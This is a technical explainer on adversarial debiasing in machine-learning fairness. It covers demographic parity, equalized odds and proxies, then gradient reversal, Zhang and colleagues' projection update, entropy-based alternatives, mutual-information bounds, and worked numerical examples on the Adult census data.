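# Adversarial debiasing: using a sensitive-attribute predictor's gradients to reduce or increase demographic signal

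## Fairness criteria and why deleting the attribute is not enough

Adversarial debiasing is a machine-learning method for controlling how much a model's internal features or output reveal about a protected attribute, such as sex, race or age band, on which decisions should not depend. Alongside the main model, engineers train a second model, the adversary, to predict the attribute. They use the gradient of the adversary's error to change the main model so that the attribute becomes harder to predict (suppression). Reversing the gradient's sign makes the attribute easier to predict (amplification). *Modeling Techniques for Machine Learning Fairness*, a survey by Wan, Zha and colleagues (2021), places the method among "in-processing" techniques, which act during training. Other techniques alter the data beforehand or adjust the predictions afterwards.

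### Encoder, task head, loss and gradient

A classifier takes an input x, such as a loan application turned into numbers, and predicts a label y, such as whether the applicant will repay. It helps to divide a neural network classifier into an encoder, which turns x into a list of numbers h called the representation, and a task head, which turns h into a prediction, usually a probability. A network has many layers, so where to divide it is partly a matter of convention. Adversarial debiasing relies on the fact that h is the task head's only input.

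Training uses a loss, which measures how wrong a prediction is. A common loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the true label. For an applicant who repaid, the loss is about 0.1 if the model gave repayment a probability of 0.9, and about 1.6 if it gave 0.2.

The network's behaviour depends on its weights, often millions of adjustable numbers. The gradient gives, for each weight, the rate at which the loss rises as that weight increases. If the rate for some weight is 3, lowering the weight by 0.01 lowers the loss by about 0.03. A gradient step changes every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and training repeats the step over many batches of examples.

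To get the gradient for the encoder's weights, the software calculates how the loss changes with each number in h, then how each of those numbers changes with each encoder weight. So any network that takes h as input and has its own loss also supplies a gradient for the encoder, even if it predicts something quite different from y.

### Proxies

Deleting the column for sex before training usually fails to keep sex out of a decision, because other columns carry the same information. Researchers call this approach fairness through unawareness.

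Suppose a firm deletes the sex column from ten years of job applications and trains a model to predict who got hired. The applications still include job histories, and nine in ten former receptionists are women, while nine in ten former forklift drivers are men. If the firm's managers used to favour men, they hired former receptionists less often than equally able forklift drivers. Gradient steps will then reduce the weight on "receptionist" because this lowers the loss, so the model reproduces the managers' preference without ever receiving anyone's sex.

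A feature that stands in for the attribute in this way is called a proxy. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) call these "redundant encodings" in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*. Some proxies are single features, such as the ZIP codes, surnames and occupations listed in *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (2026). Others are combinations of features, which are harder to find by hand. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) gives the example of a person's browsing history, which, taken as a whole, can reveal their gender.

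Amazon had this problem with an experimental tool that scored job applicants from one to five stars, according to Dastin's (2018) Reuters report, *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women*. A fuller text of the story in the Oman Observer, *Amazon scraps gender-biased secret AI recruiting tool*, adds that the tool marked down resumes containing the word "women's" and graduates of two all-women's colleges. Amazon made the tool neutral to those terms, but people familiar with the matter said it might still sort candidates in other discriminatory ways.

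In *Degendering Resumes for Fair Algorithmic Resume Screening*, Parasurama and Sedoc (2021) measured how much information about gender remains in resumes after gendered details are deleted. They took resumes from eight American IT firms and paired each man's with a woman's of similar experience, degree, field and skills, which left 348,000 resumes. They then trained classifiers to tell the sexes apart and scored them by AUROC, the chance that a classifier ranks a random woman's resume as more female than a random man's, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. A simple word-counting model scored 0.85 on the full text, 0.78 without names and other identifiers, and 0.75 once gendered words such as "waitress" were also removed. Deleting hobbies as well left the score at 0.75. BigBird, a larger language model, scored 0.82 on the same stripped text. The most predictive words included "receptionist"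 and "forklift".

Deleting more features does eventually work. Removing the 40,000 most predictive ones lowered BigBird's gender score to 0.54, but a second model that predicted which applicants got a callback had begun to perform worse well before that, once the gender score dropped below about 0.7. The 0.54 probably understates the remaining gender signal, since Parasurama and Sedoc did not retrain the gender classifier after each round of deletions, and a retrained one might have found cues that the old one did not use.

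Deleting the attribute still helps. In *Evaluating and Mitigating Gender Bias in Pre-trained Embeddings for ML-based Recruitment*, Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys (2026) used synthetic CVs, half of them men's. A classifier identified gender from the original biographies 97 to 99.5% of the time, depending on which of nine language models had encoded the text. After names, pronouns and titles were removed, its accuracy fell to between 74.5 and 80.2%. In their tests, this scrubbing improved fairness more than adversarial training on unscrubbed text did, and they recommend the adversary as a complement to scrubbing.

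Deleting the attribute can also remove information needed to correct bias. Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell (2018), in *Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning*, built a toy case in which the protected attribute r is 0 or 1 and the only other input, u, is a noisy measurement that averages one unit higher when r is 1. Ordinary training produced a score of roughly 0.7u + 0.7r, which counts group membership twice, once directly and once through u. Deleting r would remove only the direct part. When they kept r and added an adversary, the score became roughly 0.6u − 0.6r + 0.6. The negative weight on r cancels the group difference in u, so the score has the same distribution in both groups. A model without r can't make this correction. But builders usually leave the attribute out to avoid treating people differently because of it, which is why many adversarial methods use it only in training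 and not when the model makes decisions.

### Demographic parity, equalized odds and equal opportunity

"Should not depend on the attribute" can mean several incompatible things. For example, an invented lender has 100 applicants from group A and 100 from group B.

| | Group A | Group B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Would repay | 60 | 30 |
| Would not repay | 40 | 70 |
| Approved, among those who would repay | 48 | 24 |
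| Approved, among those who would not | 8 | 7 |
| Approved in all | 56 | 31 |

The base rate is the share of a group whose true label is positive: 60% in A and 30% in B.

Demographic parity requires the same rate of positive predictions in every group. The lender approves 56% of group A and 31% of group B, so it fails this criterion.

Equal opportunity, which Hardt and colleagues introduced, compares groups only among people who share one true label, usually the favourable one. Of those who would repay, the lender approves 48 out of 60 in A and 24 out of 30 in B. Both rates are 80%, so equal opportunity holds.

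Equalized odds, from the same paper, requires both equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates. The false positive rate is the share of non-repayers whom the lender approves. It is 20% in A (8 out of 40) and 10% in B (7 out of 70), so the lender's decisions don't satisfy equalized odds. The lender could fix this by making more errors in B, approving 14 non-repayers instead of 7, or by becoming stricter in A. Either way, the overall approval rates would still differ.

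A perfect predictor approves exactly the 60 people in A and the 30 in B who would repay. Its true positive rate is 100% and its false positive rate is zero in both groups, so it satisfies equalized odds and equal opportunity. But it violates demographic parity, because it approves 60% of A and 30% of B. To achieve parity, the lender would have to refuse some people who would repay or approve some who would not, so a predictor that satisfies demographic parity can't be perfectly accurate when base rates differ.

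Hardt and colleagues criticize demographic parity for this, and they repeat an older objection from Dwork and others that parity does not guarantee fairness. The lender could satisfy parity exactly by approving 30 good payers from A and 30 bad ones from B. Hardt and colleagues point out that something similar can happen without malice when the training data contain few people from one group.

Those objections are strongest when the label y is trustworthy. Equalized odds treats y as the truth, so if y records past decisions by biased managers, a model can satisfy the criterion while repeating those decisions. Demographic parity does not use y. It also fits a principle of equal access, and for that reason Chen, Qian and Chen (2026), in *FairITR*, adopt a version of it for rules that assign people to one of several treatments, citing the American law against discrimination in credit. All the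 criteria here share a limit that Hardt and colleagues concede. They depend only on counts like those in the table, but two situations with identical counts can have different causes and call for different judgements about what is fair.

### Why a failed prediction of the attribute is useful

Adversarial debiasing changes the representation h instead of removing suspect columns. If even a good predictor cannot predict the attribute from h better than chance, then h carries no usable information about the attribute, and no decision computed from h alone can depend on it. This covers proxies nobody has thought of, including combinations of features, because the predictor is trained to use any signal of the attribute in h.

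*Censoring Representations with an Adversary* (Edwards and Storkey, 2015) turned this into a bound, which the table illustrates. If someone sees only the lender's decisions and guesses "group A" for everyone approved and "group B" for everyone refused, they are right about 56 people in A and 69 in B, or 125 out of 200 (62.5%). That is 12.5 points better than a coin toss, half of the 25-point gap in approval rates. The task head therefore already predicts the attribute, and the best possible predictor from h must do at least as well. So if the best predictor reaches only 52% on two groups of equal size, the gap in approval rates cannot exceed 4 points.

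The bound applies to the best attribute predictor in a family of models that includes the task head, so a badly trained adversary that scores 52% establishes nothing. The bound limits the gap in approval rates, which gives demographic parity. A perfect task predictor's decisions would let an observer guess the group correctly 65% of the time, so a representation stripped of the attribute cannot support perfect prediction when base rates differ. For equalized odds, the attribute predictor has to fail among people who share the same true label.

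### Origins and present use

Edwards and Storkey trace the idea of training one network against another's predictions to Jürgen Schmidhuber's 1991 work. It became widely known through *Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014). They trained one network to produce synthetic data, such as images, and another to distinguish that data from real examples. Each network's progress supplied the training signal for the other.

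In *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation* (2014, published 2015), Ganin and Lempitsky applied a similar contest to internal features. They were working on domain adaptation, where a model has labels for one kind of data, such as synthetic images, but has to work on another, such as photographs. They attached a classifier that predicted which kind of data each example came from, and trained the encoder to make that prediction fail. Their method, gradient reversal, passes the features forward unchanged but multiplies the classifier's gradient by a negative number, −λ, on its way back to the encoder.

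Edwards and Storkey drew on the longer account in *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (2015), replacing the domain with a protected attribute. Their system has an encoder, a task head, an adversary and a decoder that reconstructs the input x from the representation h, so that h stays useful for other tasks. The loss is a weighted sum of reconstruction error, task error and the adversary's success. Instead of using gradient reversal, they alternated between updating the adversary and updating the rest of the system. They argued that one advantage of this approach is that one party can clean the representation and another can build any predictor on top of it.

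Edwards and Storkey tested their system on the Adult census records, with sex as the attribute, and on hospital records of diabetes patients, with race as the attribute. The task on the Adult data is to predict whether someone earns over $50,000. They scored each model by its accuracy minus a multiple of the gap in positive predictions between groups. For most of the multiples they tried, their system scored higher than an earlier method by Zemel and others, which assigns people to clusters chosen to reveal nothing about the group, though each comparison rests on only five random splits of the data. Raising the adversary's weight relative to the task's narrowed the gap only up to a point. The attribute can be almost anything with a label, and they also used the same scheme to remove overlaid text from photographs of faces.

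Fairness papers over the next few years used the method for different goals. Beutel and others (2017) targeted equal opportunity, and Madras and others (2018) sought representations that do not vary with group membership. Zhang and others gave the adversary the model's output as input, covered all three criteria, and added an update rule that stops the task's gradient from helping the adversary.

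The method remains in use, often alongside other techniques. Chen and colleagues attach an adversary to the last hidden layer of their network and add a separate penalty because adversarial training can be unstable. *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) builds gradient reversal into the pretraining of general-purpose models for tables. The survey *Toward Fair Speech Technologies* (2026) describes plain gradient reversal as the foundational adversarial strategy.

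Adversarial debiasing is also a standard baseline. *Software Fairness Dilemma* (2025) counts it among the three most widely adopted bias mitigation methods, and *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet* (2026) includes it among eight traditional methods. Other methods often outperform it. On the Adult data, *Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer* (2025) found it less accurate and further from demographic parity than two simpler penalties. *Accuracy Is Not Enough* (2026) tested it on models that predict students' performance and found almost no effect on bias except in one run, where accuracy collapsed.

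## How the predictor's gradient changes a representation

### The min-max objective

Adversarial debiasing trains the weights of the encoder, the task head and the adversary together. The task loss L_task is low when the task head assigns high probability to the true label y, and the adversary's loss L_adv is low when the adversary assigns high probability to the true attribute a. Both are usually cross-entropies, the negative log of that probability averaged over the examples.

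Gradient steps lower a different quantity for each set of weights:

- The adversary's weights change to lower L_adv.
- The task head's weights change to lower L_task.
- The encoder's weights change to lower L_task − λ L_adv.

The encoder minimizes the task loss minus λ times the adversary's loss, so a step can lower this objective by making the label y easier to predict or by making the sensitive attribute a harder to predict. The weight λ sets the trade-off between the two losses. With λ = 2, a rise of 0.1 in the adversary's loss offsets a rise of 0.2 in the task loss.

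Researchers combine the three aims into one min-max problem:

min over encoder and task head, max over adversary, of L_task − λ L_adv

The objective is maximized over the adversary because raising −λ L_adv means lowering L_adv. A solution is a saddle point, where changing the encoder and task head alone can't lower the expression and changing the adversary alone can't raise it. *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data* (Elazar and Goldberg, 2018) uses this objective on tweets. In one of its set-ups, y is whether a tweet is positive or negative, a is its author's race, and h is the final state of a network that processes the tweet word by word.

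The task loss also rules out a trivial solution. Zhao, Tian and colleagues (2019) point out in *Trade-offs and Guarantees of Adversarial Representation Learning for Information Obfuscation* that an encoder could defeat every adversary by mapping all inputs to the same constant. But h would then be useless for predicting y, so L_task would be high.

### Gradient reversal

Write θ for the encoder's weights and η for the step size. The encoder's update is then

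θ ← θ − η (∂L_task/∂θ − λ ∂L_adv/∂θ)

The task head and the adversary each follow the ordinary gradient of their own loss. Standard training software can't run this directly because it minimizes a single loss over all the weights, while L_adv must have opposite signs in the encoder's and the adversary's updates.

The chain rule offers a way out. The encoder's weights affect L_adv only through h, so

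∂L_adv/∂θ = ∂L_adv/∂h × ∂h/∂θ

Multiplying ∂L_adv/∂h by −λ therefore has the same effect on the encoder as multiplying the whole gradient. Ganin and Lempitsky's gradient reversal layer does this where h enters the adversary, after the backward pass has computed the adversary's own gradient with the normal sign. The software can then minimise the plain sum L_task + L_adv and update all three sets of weights correctly from a single backward pass.

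Ganin and Lempitsky call the layer a "pseudo-function" because no real function leaves its input unchanged and has a slope of −λ. As a result, the training loss reported by the software, L_task + L_adv, isn't what the encoder minimises. Successful suppression raises L_adv, so the reported loss can go up when training is working.

The sign of the adversary's gradient should be reversed only once for the encoder. If a programmer inserts the reversal layer and also writes the loss as L_task − λ L_adv, the two reversals cancel. The encoder then learns to make the attribute easier to predict, while the adversary learns to predict it incorrectly.

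Doing everything in one pass is especially convenient when the attribute keeps changing. *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* picks a random column as the protected attribute for each pretraining task. With gradient reversal, one prediction head serves all of these tasks, whereas separate adversaries would have to be retrained for each one. However, the plain layer applies the same λ everywhere. According to the survey *Toward Fair Speech Technologies*, it can leave too much of the attribute in a recording when the cues occur in a few short stretches of sound.

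The multiplier on the adversary's gradient can have any sign:

- With −λ, the encoder moves to raise the adversary's loss, which is suppression.
- With 0, the adversary still learns to predict the attribute from h, but the encoder ignores it. The adversary is then a passive probe, which measures how much of the attribute ordinary training puts into h.
- With +λ, the encoder moves to lower the adversary's loss, which is amplification.

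The effect of setting λ to zero depends on where λ is applied. If it scales the gradient inside the reversal layer, the adversary still learns to predict the attribute but no longer changes the representation, so it acts as a probe. If λ multiplies L_adv in the loss, setting it to zero also stops the adversary from learning. *Mitigating Demographic Disparities in Explanation-Human Alignment via Rationale Regularization* (2026), which trains a language model to base its classifications on the words that people consider relevant, disables the adversarial branch when the weight is zero.

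A plus sign gives ordinary multi-task learning, where one encoder serves two predictors. Ganin and Lempitsky warn that without the −λ factor, training would make the features of the two groups more dissimilar. Some designs use this effect on purpose. In *Learning Private Representations through Entropy-based Adversarial Training*, Klein and Nabi (2025) train one part of the representation to predict the private attribute and the other to hide it, then discard the first part.

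### One step in numbers

To illustrate the signs with a small example, let the representation be two numbers, h = (h1, h2), starting at h = (1, 0.5) for a person with a = 1 and y = 1. The logistic function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) turns any number into a probability. The adversary's probability that a = 1 is σ(2h1), which depends only on h1. The task head's probability that y = 1 is σ(h1 + h2), which depends on both numbers.

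At the start, the adversary gives the true attribute a probability of σ(2) = 0.881, and the task head gives the true label σ(1.5) = 0.818. For a logistic predictor, the gradient of the loss is minus the probability still missing from the truth, times the weight on each input:

- The task head is missing 0.182 and has a weight of 1 on both numbers, so its gradient is (−0.182, −0.182).
- The adversary is missing 0.119 and has weights of 2 and 0, so its gradient is (−0.238, 0).

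Each step subtracts the gradient. For simplicity, the steps here change h directly, with step size 1 and λ = 1, and keep both predictors fixed. In real training, the steps change the encoder's weights instead, which moves the representations of many people at once.

| Step | h afterwards | Adversary's probability for the true attribute | Task head's probability for the true label |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
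| Start | (1, 0.5) | 0.881 | 0.818 |
| Task gradient alone | (1.182, 0.682) | 0.914 | 0.866 |
| Task gradient with reversal | (0.944, 0.682) | 0.869 | 0.836 |
| Projection plus reversal | (0.762, 0.682) | 0.821 | 0.809 |
| Amplification | (1.421, 0.682) | 0.945 | 0.891 |

The task step alone raises both numbers in h by 0.182, which makes the task head more confident. As an unintended side effect, it also increases the demographic signal and makes the adversary more confident, because h1 helps with both predictions.

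Reversal subtracts the adversary's gradient from the task's, which gives (−0.182 + 0.238, −0.182) = (0.056, −0.182). h1 falls slightly, while h2 rises as before. The adversary's probability drops to 0.869. The task head still improves, to 0.836, because the rise in h2 outweighs the fall in h1, but it improves less than with the task step alone.

Amplification adds the two gradients, so h1 rises by 0.421 and the adversary's probability reaches 0.945. The task head also does better than with its own gradient alone (0.891 against 0.866), because in this example the attribute's feature is also evidence for the label. Someone who looked only at task accuracy could see this as an improvement.

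With a smaller λ, the attribute signal can grow despite the reversal. At λ = 0.5, h1 rises by 0.182 − 0.119 = 0.063, and the adversary's probability goes up to 0.893. The minus sign guarantees only that h carries less of the attribute than it would after the task step alone. To reduce the signal below its starting point in this example, λ has to exceed 0.182/0.238, or about 0.77.

### The projection update

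Zhang and colleagues designed their update rule to deal with this problem. Let g be the gradient of the task loss with respect to the main model's weights, and u the gradient of the adversary's loss with respect to the same weights. The main model steps against

g − proj_u(g) − α u

Here proj_u(g) is the component of g along u, calculated as (g·u / u·u) u, and α has the same role as λ.

The first term, g, improves the task prediction. Subtracting the projection removes the part of g along the adversary's gradient, so a small step no longer helps the adversary. In the example, the part of (−0.182, −0.182) along (−0.238, 0) is (−0.182, 0), which leaves (0, −0.182). A step using only this remainder keeps the adversary's probability at 0.881 and raises the task head's to 0.843.

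The last term, −α u, raises the adversary's loss. Zhang and colleagues include it because a model without it would never work against the adversary and, since each step uses a random batch of examples, would probably end up helping it. With α = 1, the full step in the example is (0.238, −0.182), and h1 falls to 0.762. The adversary's probability drops to 0.821, the lowest in the table. The task head's drops to 0.809, below where it started, so this step gives up some task performance to remove the attribute.

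The projection lies along u, so the whole rule can be rewritten as

g − (α + g·u / u·u) u

This is ordinary gradient reversal with a λ that changes at each step. In the example, the effective λ is 1 + 0.77 = 1.77. λ goes up when the task step would help the adversary, because g·u is positive. If the task step would hurt the adversary, g·u is negative and λ goes down, so the projection also removes some of the suppression that the task step would have produced on its own.

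Fairlearn, an open-source Python library, implements the rule and documents it in *Adversarial Mitigation*. Users choose α to set how strongly to enforce the fairness criterion. Roh, Lee and colleagues (2020), however, dropped the projection in *FR-Train* because it made training less stable in their experiments.

### Why a weight on the attribute can turn negative

In Zhang and colleagues' toy case, r is the protected attribute and u is a noisy measurement. The adversary changed the model's score from about 0.7u + 0.7r to about 0.6u − 0.6r + 0.6. The way they generated the data explains these weights.

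Each person has a value r, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and a hidden quantity v whose mean is r. Two noisy readings of v are u and w. The model receives u and r, and the label y is 1 if w is above zero. All the noise has variance 1.

Without an adversary, the model does best by estimating v. Since u and r are equally reliable clues to v, the best estimate is their average, (u + r)/2. Ordinary training therefore gives u and r the same weight, 0.7.

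The adversary receives only the model's output, the score 0.7u + 0.7r. Since u averages one unit higher among people with r = 1, their scores average 1.4 higher. An adversary that guesses r = 1 for high scores is correct about 76% of the time. The reversed gradient lowers the scores of people with r = 1 and raises everyone else's.

Reducing the weight on r is the least damaging way to narrow the gap, because it shifts one whole group relative to the other and preserves the differences between people within each group. Reducing the weight on u would also narrow the gap but would lose information about v, so the weight on r falls. When it reaches zero, the model uses u alone, and the adversary is still right about 64% of the time because u differs between the groups. The gradient keeps pushing the weight on r down until it is exactly the negative of the weight on u. The score then depends on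 u − r, which has the same distribution in both groups, so the adversary can do no better than chance.

The remaining numbers are close to those expected of the best predictor based on u − r. When u − r is zero, y is 1 about 65% of the time, and σ(0.6) is 0.65. So training with the adversary produced roughly the most accurate model that satisfies demographic parity here, at least among models that depend on u − r.

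The correction treats people with the same measurement differently. For someone with u = 1, the original model gives a probability of 0.67 if r is 0 and 0.80 if r is 1. The debiased model gives 0.77 if r is 0 and 0.65 if r is 1.

### A wrong adversary or an uncertain one

The objective so far rewards the encoder for increasing the adversary's loss. That loss is highest when the adversary is confidently wrong, but if the adversary is always wrong about a two-valued attribute, reversing its predictions recovers the attribute exactly.

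In the earlier example with the adversary σ(2h1), say people with a = 1 start at h1 = 1 and people with a = 0 start at h1 = −1. If the adversary stays fixed, gradient reversal moves the two groups towards each other and then past zero. Once they have swapped places, the adversary gives everyone's true attribute a probability of 0.119, so its loss is 2.13, about three times the 0.69 of a coin toss. But the attribute can still be predicted from h exactly as well as before, by flipping the adversary's answers.

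Zhao and colleagues prove a general version of this. They measure an attribute predictor by the absolute difference between how often it outputs 1 for members of group 1 and how often it does so for everyone else. This difference is largest when the predictor is always right or always wrong. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2022) found the same problem when altering photographs to hide gender from a finished model. In *Fairness-aware Adversarial Perturbation Towards Bias Mitigation for Deployed Deep Models*, they warn that maximising the adversary's loss alone pushes a woman's representation to the male side.

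Another approach trains the encoder to make the adversary uncertain. Entropy measures this uncertainty. For two groups, it is highest at 50/50 and zero when one group gets all the probability. In *Mitigating Information Leakage in Image Representations*, Roy and Boddeti (2019) train the encoder to maximise the entropy of the adversary's prediction, while the adversary still learns to predict the attribute. The closely related confusion loss compares the adversary's prediction with a uniform guess. *Turning a Blind Eye* (2018) uses it to remove unwanted variation from image features, alternating between training the attribute classifiers and training the features to confuse them.

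The table shows how far h1 would move under each aim in one step of size 1, for a person with a = 1 and the same fixed adversary. It also includes training with inverted labels, which updates the encoder to make the adversary predict the opposite group.

| Position of h1 | High adversary loss (reversal) | Inverted labels | Maximum entropy | Confusion loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | −0.005 | −1.995 | −0.030 | −0.995 |
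| 1 | −0.238 | −1.762 | −0.420 | −0.762 |
| 0 | −1.000 | −1.000 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 | −1.762 | −0.238 | +0.420 | +0.762 |

At h1 = 0 the adversary predicts both groups with equal probability, so suppression should stop there. Gradient reversal keeps pushing the representation past this point, and the push gets stronger on the other side. Training on inverted labels also pushes it past zero. Updates from the maximum-entropy and confusion losses stop at zero, and they move any representation that has overshot back toward it.

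Reversal has a different weakness in the top row, where the adversary is very confident and right: it barely moves h1. *Adversarial Discriminative Domain Adaptation* (Tzeng, Saenko and colleagues, 2017) describes this problem early in training, when the adversary learns quickly and its gradient vanishes. Inverted labels give a much stronger gradient there, but Tzeng and colleagues expect them to cause oscillation when both groups' features can move, because the adversary "can simply flip the sign of its prediction". Maximum entropy also has a weak gradient in the top row. Of the four, only the confusion loss has a strong gradient far from zero and no gradient at zero.

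All of this assumes that the adversary lags behind the encoder. If the adversary were retrained to optimality after every step, it would reverse its predictions as soon as the groups crossed, and the encoder would gain nothing from the crossing. An optimal adversary's average loss equals the average entropy of its predictions, so maximizing its loss would be the same as maximizing its entropy. Roy and Boddeti accept that the original objective has a sound solution, but they are concerned that practical training may not reach it.

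With three or more groups, a high loss can mask remaining group information even without any crossing. In Roy and Boddeti's example, an adversary assigns a probability of 0.33 to the true group and either 0.17 and 0.5 or 0.33 and 0.33 to the other two. The loss is the same in both cases, but the uneven prediction still carries information about which group is likely. For attributes with many values, such as a person's identity, Klein and Nabi concentrate the confusion on the values most similar to the true one, because confusing a face with a very different face is easy and hides little.

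The entropy aim also lets the encoder learn from examples where the true attribute is missing, because calculating entropy doesn't require it, although the adversary still needs labels. A uniform target has a drawback when groups differ in size, because no encoder can keep a well-trained adversary's predictions uniform. If 80% of people belong to one group, an adversary that learns nothing from h will predict that group with probability 0.8, not 0.5.

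The measured benefit of maximum entropy is uncertain. Roy and Boddeti trained new attackers on the finished representations. On artificial data with four clusters of points, the attacker's accuracy was 63% with maximum entropy and 70% with the original objective. On photographs of faces, where the attribute was one of five lighting directions, its accuracy was 40% with maximum entropy and 57% with the original objective, with no loss in recognising the person.

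Roy and Boddeti's result on the Adult census data, 65.5% against 67.7% for predicting sex, means little because about two thirds of the people in Zhang and colleagues' test set from the same data are men, so always answering "male" would do about as well as either attacker. The published figures for German credit records also conflict. Roy and Boddeti report 72.7% for maximum entropy and 80.2% for the original objective, but Klein and Nabi's comparison, which takes its baseline figures from earlier papers, lists 80% for both. It also lists 57% for both on the face photographs. The argument for aiming at uncertainty is sound, but these experiments don't settle how much it helps.

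### What the adversary's loss says about information

Mutual information gives the adversary's loss a precise meaning. Let H(a) be the entropy of the attribute before anyone sees h. For two groups of equal size it is 0.693, using natural logarithms. Let H(a|h) be the average entropy that remains after seeing h. The mutual information is the difference:

I(a; h) = H(a) − H(a|h)

It is zero exactly when h and a are independent.

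The link to training is an identity that Gupta, Ferber and colleagues (2021), in *Controllable Guarantees for Fair Outcomes via Contrastive Information Estimation*, state for any predictor. Applied to the adversary, it reads

L_adv = H(a|h) + (a penalty for the adversary's own errors)

The penalty is the average divergence between the adversary's probabilities and the true ones. It is never negative, and is zero only if the two match exactly. So the lowest achievable cross-entropy is H(a|h), as Zhao and colleagues show. Against a perfect adversary, an encoder that raises L_adv therefore raises H(a|h). Because the data fix H(a), this reduces the mutual information between a and h.

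Roh and colleagues prove the same relation for an adversary that takes the model's prediction as input instead of h. Zhang and colleagues use this relation to show that if the best possible adversary that takes only the prediction as input has a loss of H(a), then the prediction is independent of the attribute, which is demographic parity.

Real adversaries aren't perfect, and the error goes in an unhelpful direction. Rearranging the identity gives

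I(a; h) ≥ H(a) − L_adv

In *Towards Poisoning Fair Representations*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) derive this bound for binary attributes and note that it is tight only when the classifier recovers the true probabilities. The adversary's loss therefore gives only a lower bound on how much information h contains about the attribute. During training, the encoder can raise L_adv either by removing that information or by increasing the adversary's errors, and we can't tell which from L_adv alone.

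Gupta and colleagues prove that the mutual information I(a; h) limits the gap in positive predictions between groups for every decision rule that uses only h, so the guarantee is strong if the mutual information really is low. *Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference* (2025) builds on the same result. For two groups of equal size, a standard inequality limits the gap to at most √(2 I(a; h)).

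Because of the square root, guaranteeing a small gap requires very low mutual information. The lender from the earlier example approved 56% of group A and 31% of group B. An ideal adversary that saw only those decisions would have a loss of 0.661, compared with 0.693 for guessing. The difference of 0.032 is the mutual information, and it corresponds to a 25-point gap in approvals. To guarantee a gap of at most 4 points this way, the mutual information has to be below 0.0008, so the best adversary's loss would have to be above 0.692. A loss curve that looks flat at chance level may still be too low to guarantee this.

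Zhao and colleagues offer a different guarantee, a minimum error rate for any attacker, but it is loose. If h contains no information about an attribute with two equally common values, every attacker is wrong half the time, yet their formula gives a minimum of only about 19%.

The choice of adversary also limits which information about a affects the gradient. Suppose h has two numbers, each independently 1 or −1 with equal chance, and a is 1 when they match and 0 otherwise. Neither number alone helps predict a, so a logistic adversary, which uses only a weighted sum of the two, can't get its average loss below the 0.693 of a 50/50 guess. A small neural network could predict a perfectly. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) argues that fair-representation methods of this kind minimise only the information that the adversary's family of models can use. In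 its experiments, when features were trained against one family, predictors from other families could usually extract more information about the attribute than that family could.

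## What the adversary is shown and which kind of fairness results

An adversary can only remove information that it can find in its own input, so the choice of input largely decides which fairness criterion training works towards. Zhang and colleagues attach theirs to the main model's output, the predicted probability ŷ, and offer three versions:

- For demographic parity, the adversary receives ŷ alone.
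- For equalized odds, it receives ŷ and the true label y.
- For equal opportunity, it receives ŷ but trains only on examples with one true label, such as applicants who repaid.

In each case ŷ has to be the probability, because a hard yes or no would block the gradient.

The proof for demographic parity follows from the earlier result about information. The best possible adversary's loss is H(a|ŷ), which equals H(a) only if the prediction and the attribute are independent.

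If the adversary also receives the true label y, its lowest possible loss is H(a|ŷ, y), and the benchmark becomes H(a|y). These are equal only if ŷ and a are independent among people with the same true label, which is equalized odds. The adversary may still be able to predict the attribute partly from y alone, but that doesn't affect the main model's training, because the main model can't change the true labels.

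The invented lender from earlier, whose decisions satisfy equal opportunity but neither of the other two criteria, shows the difference.

| Adversary's input | Best loss without the lender's decisions | Best loss with them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Decision, all applicants | 0.693 | 0.661 |
| Decision and true label, all applicants | 0.647 | 0.642 |
| Decision, only applicants who would repay | 0.637 | 0.637 |

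The first adversary would push the lender to close the 25-point gap in approvals. The second would push it to change only its false positives, and the third would change nothing. Chance-level accuracy also differs between the adversaries. In this example, guessing "group A" for everyone who would repay and "group B" for everyone else is right 65% of the time, so an equalized-odds adversary with 65% accuracy may have learned nothing from the decisions.

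Meeting one fairness criterion can leave another far from met. *Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer* reports that, on the Adult census data, a penalty aimed at demographic parity cut the gap in positive predictions between the sexes to 1.3 points but left a 20-point gap in error rates. The mix of groups and labels in the adversary's training sample also matters because it changes which differences the adversary learns to use.

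### Equalized odds on the Adult census data

Zhang and colleagues tested the second version on the Adult data, with sex as the protected attribute and an income above $50,000 as the label. The main model was a logistic regression, which passes a weighted sum of the inputs through the logistic function. The adversary first pushed ŷ toward 0 or 1 by a learned amount, to approximate a yes-or-no decision. It then predicted sex from a weighted sum of the resulting value s and the products s × y and s × (1 − y). The two products let the adversary use the prediction differently for high earners and for everyone else.

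Giving the adversary the right input was not enough by itself. Early models often ended up closer to demographic parity than to equalized odds, and Zhang and colleagues got better results by raising the adversary's weight over the course of training. They then compared a model trained with the adversary to one trained without it on 16,281 test records:

| | Women, without | Women, with | Men, without | Men, with |
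| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| High earners identified | 325 | 327 | 2,062 | 1,840 |
| High earners missed | 265 | 263 | 1,194 | 1,416 |
| Others predicted to be high earners | 120 | 313 | 697 | 533 |
| Others identified | 4,711 | 4,518 | 6,907 | 7,071 |
| False negative rate | 0.449 | 0.446 | 0.367 | 0.435 |
| False positive rate | 0.025 | 0.065 | 0.092 | 0.070 |

Overall accuracy fell from 86.0% to 84.5%. The gap in false negative rates shrank from about 8 percentage points to 1, and the gap in false positive rates from about 7 points to half a point. By the standard of equalized odds, this is a good result for a small loss of accuracy.

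The result looks worse in counts. Parity in false negatives came almost entirely from missing more high-earning men. The debiased model correctly identified 222 fewer of them and only two more high-earning women. Parity in false positives came from both groups, with 193 more errors among women and 164 fewer among men. The model now predicts a high income for 640 women instead of 445, but nearly all of the additional predictions are wrong. The share of high-income predictions that were correct fell from 73% to 51% for women and rose from 75% to 78% for men.

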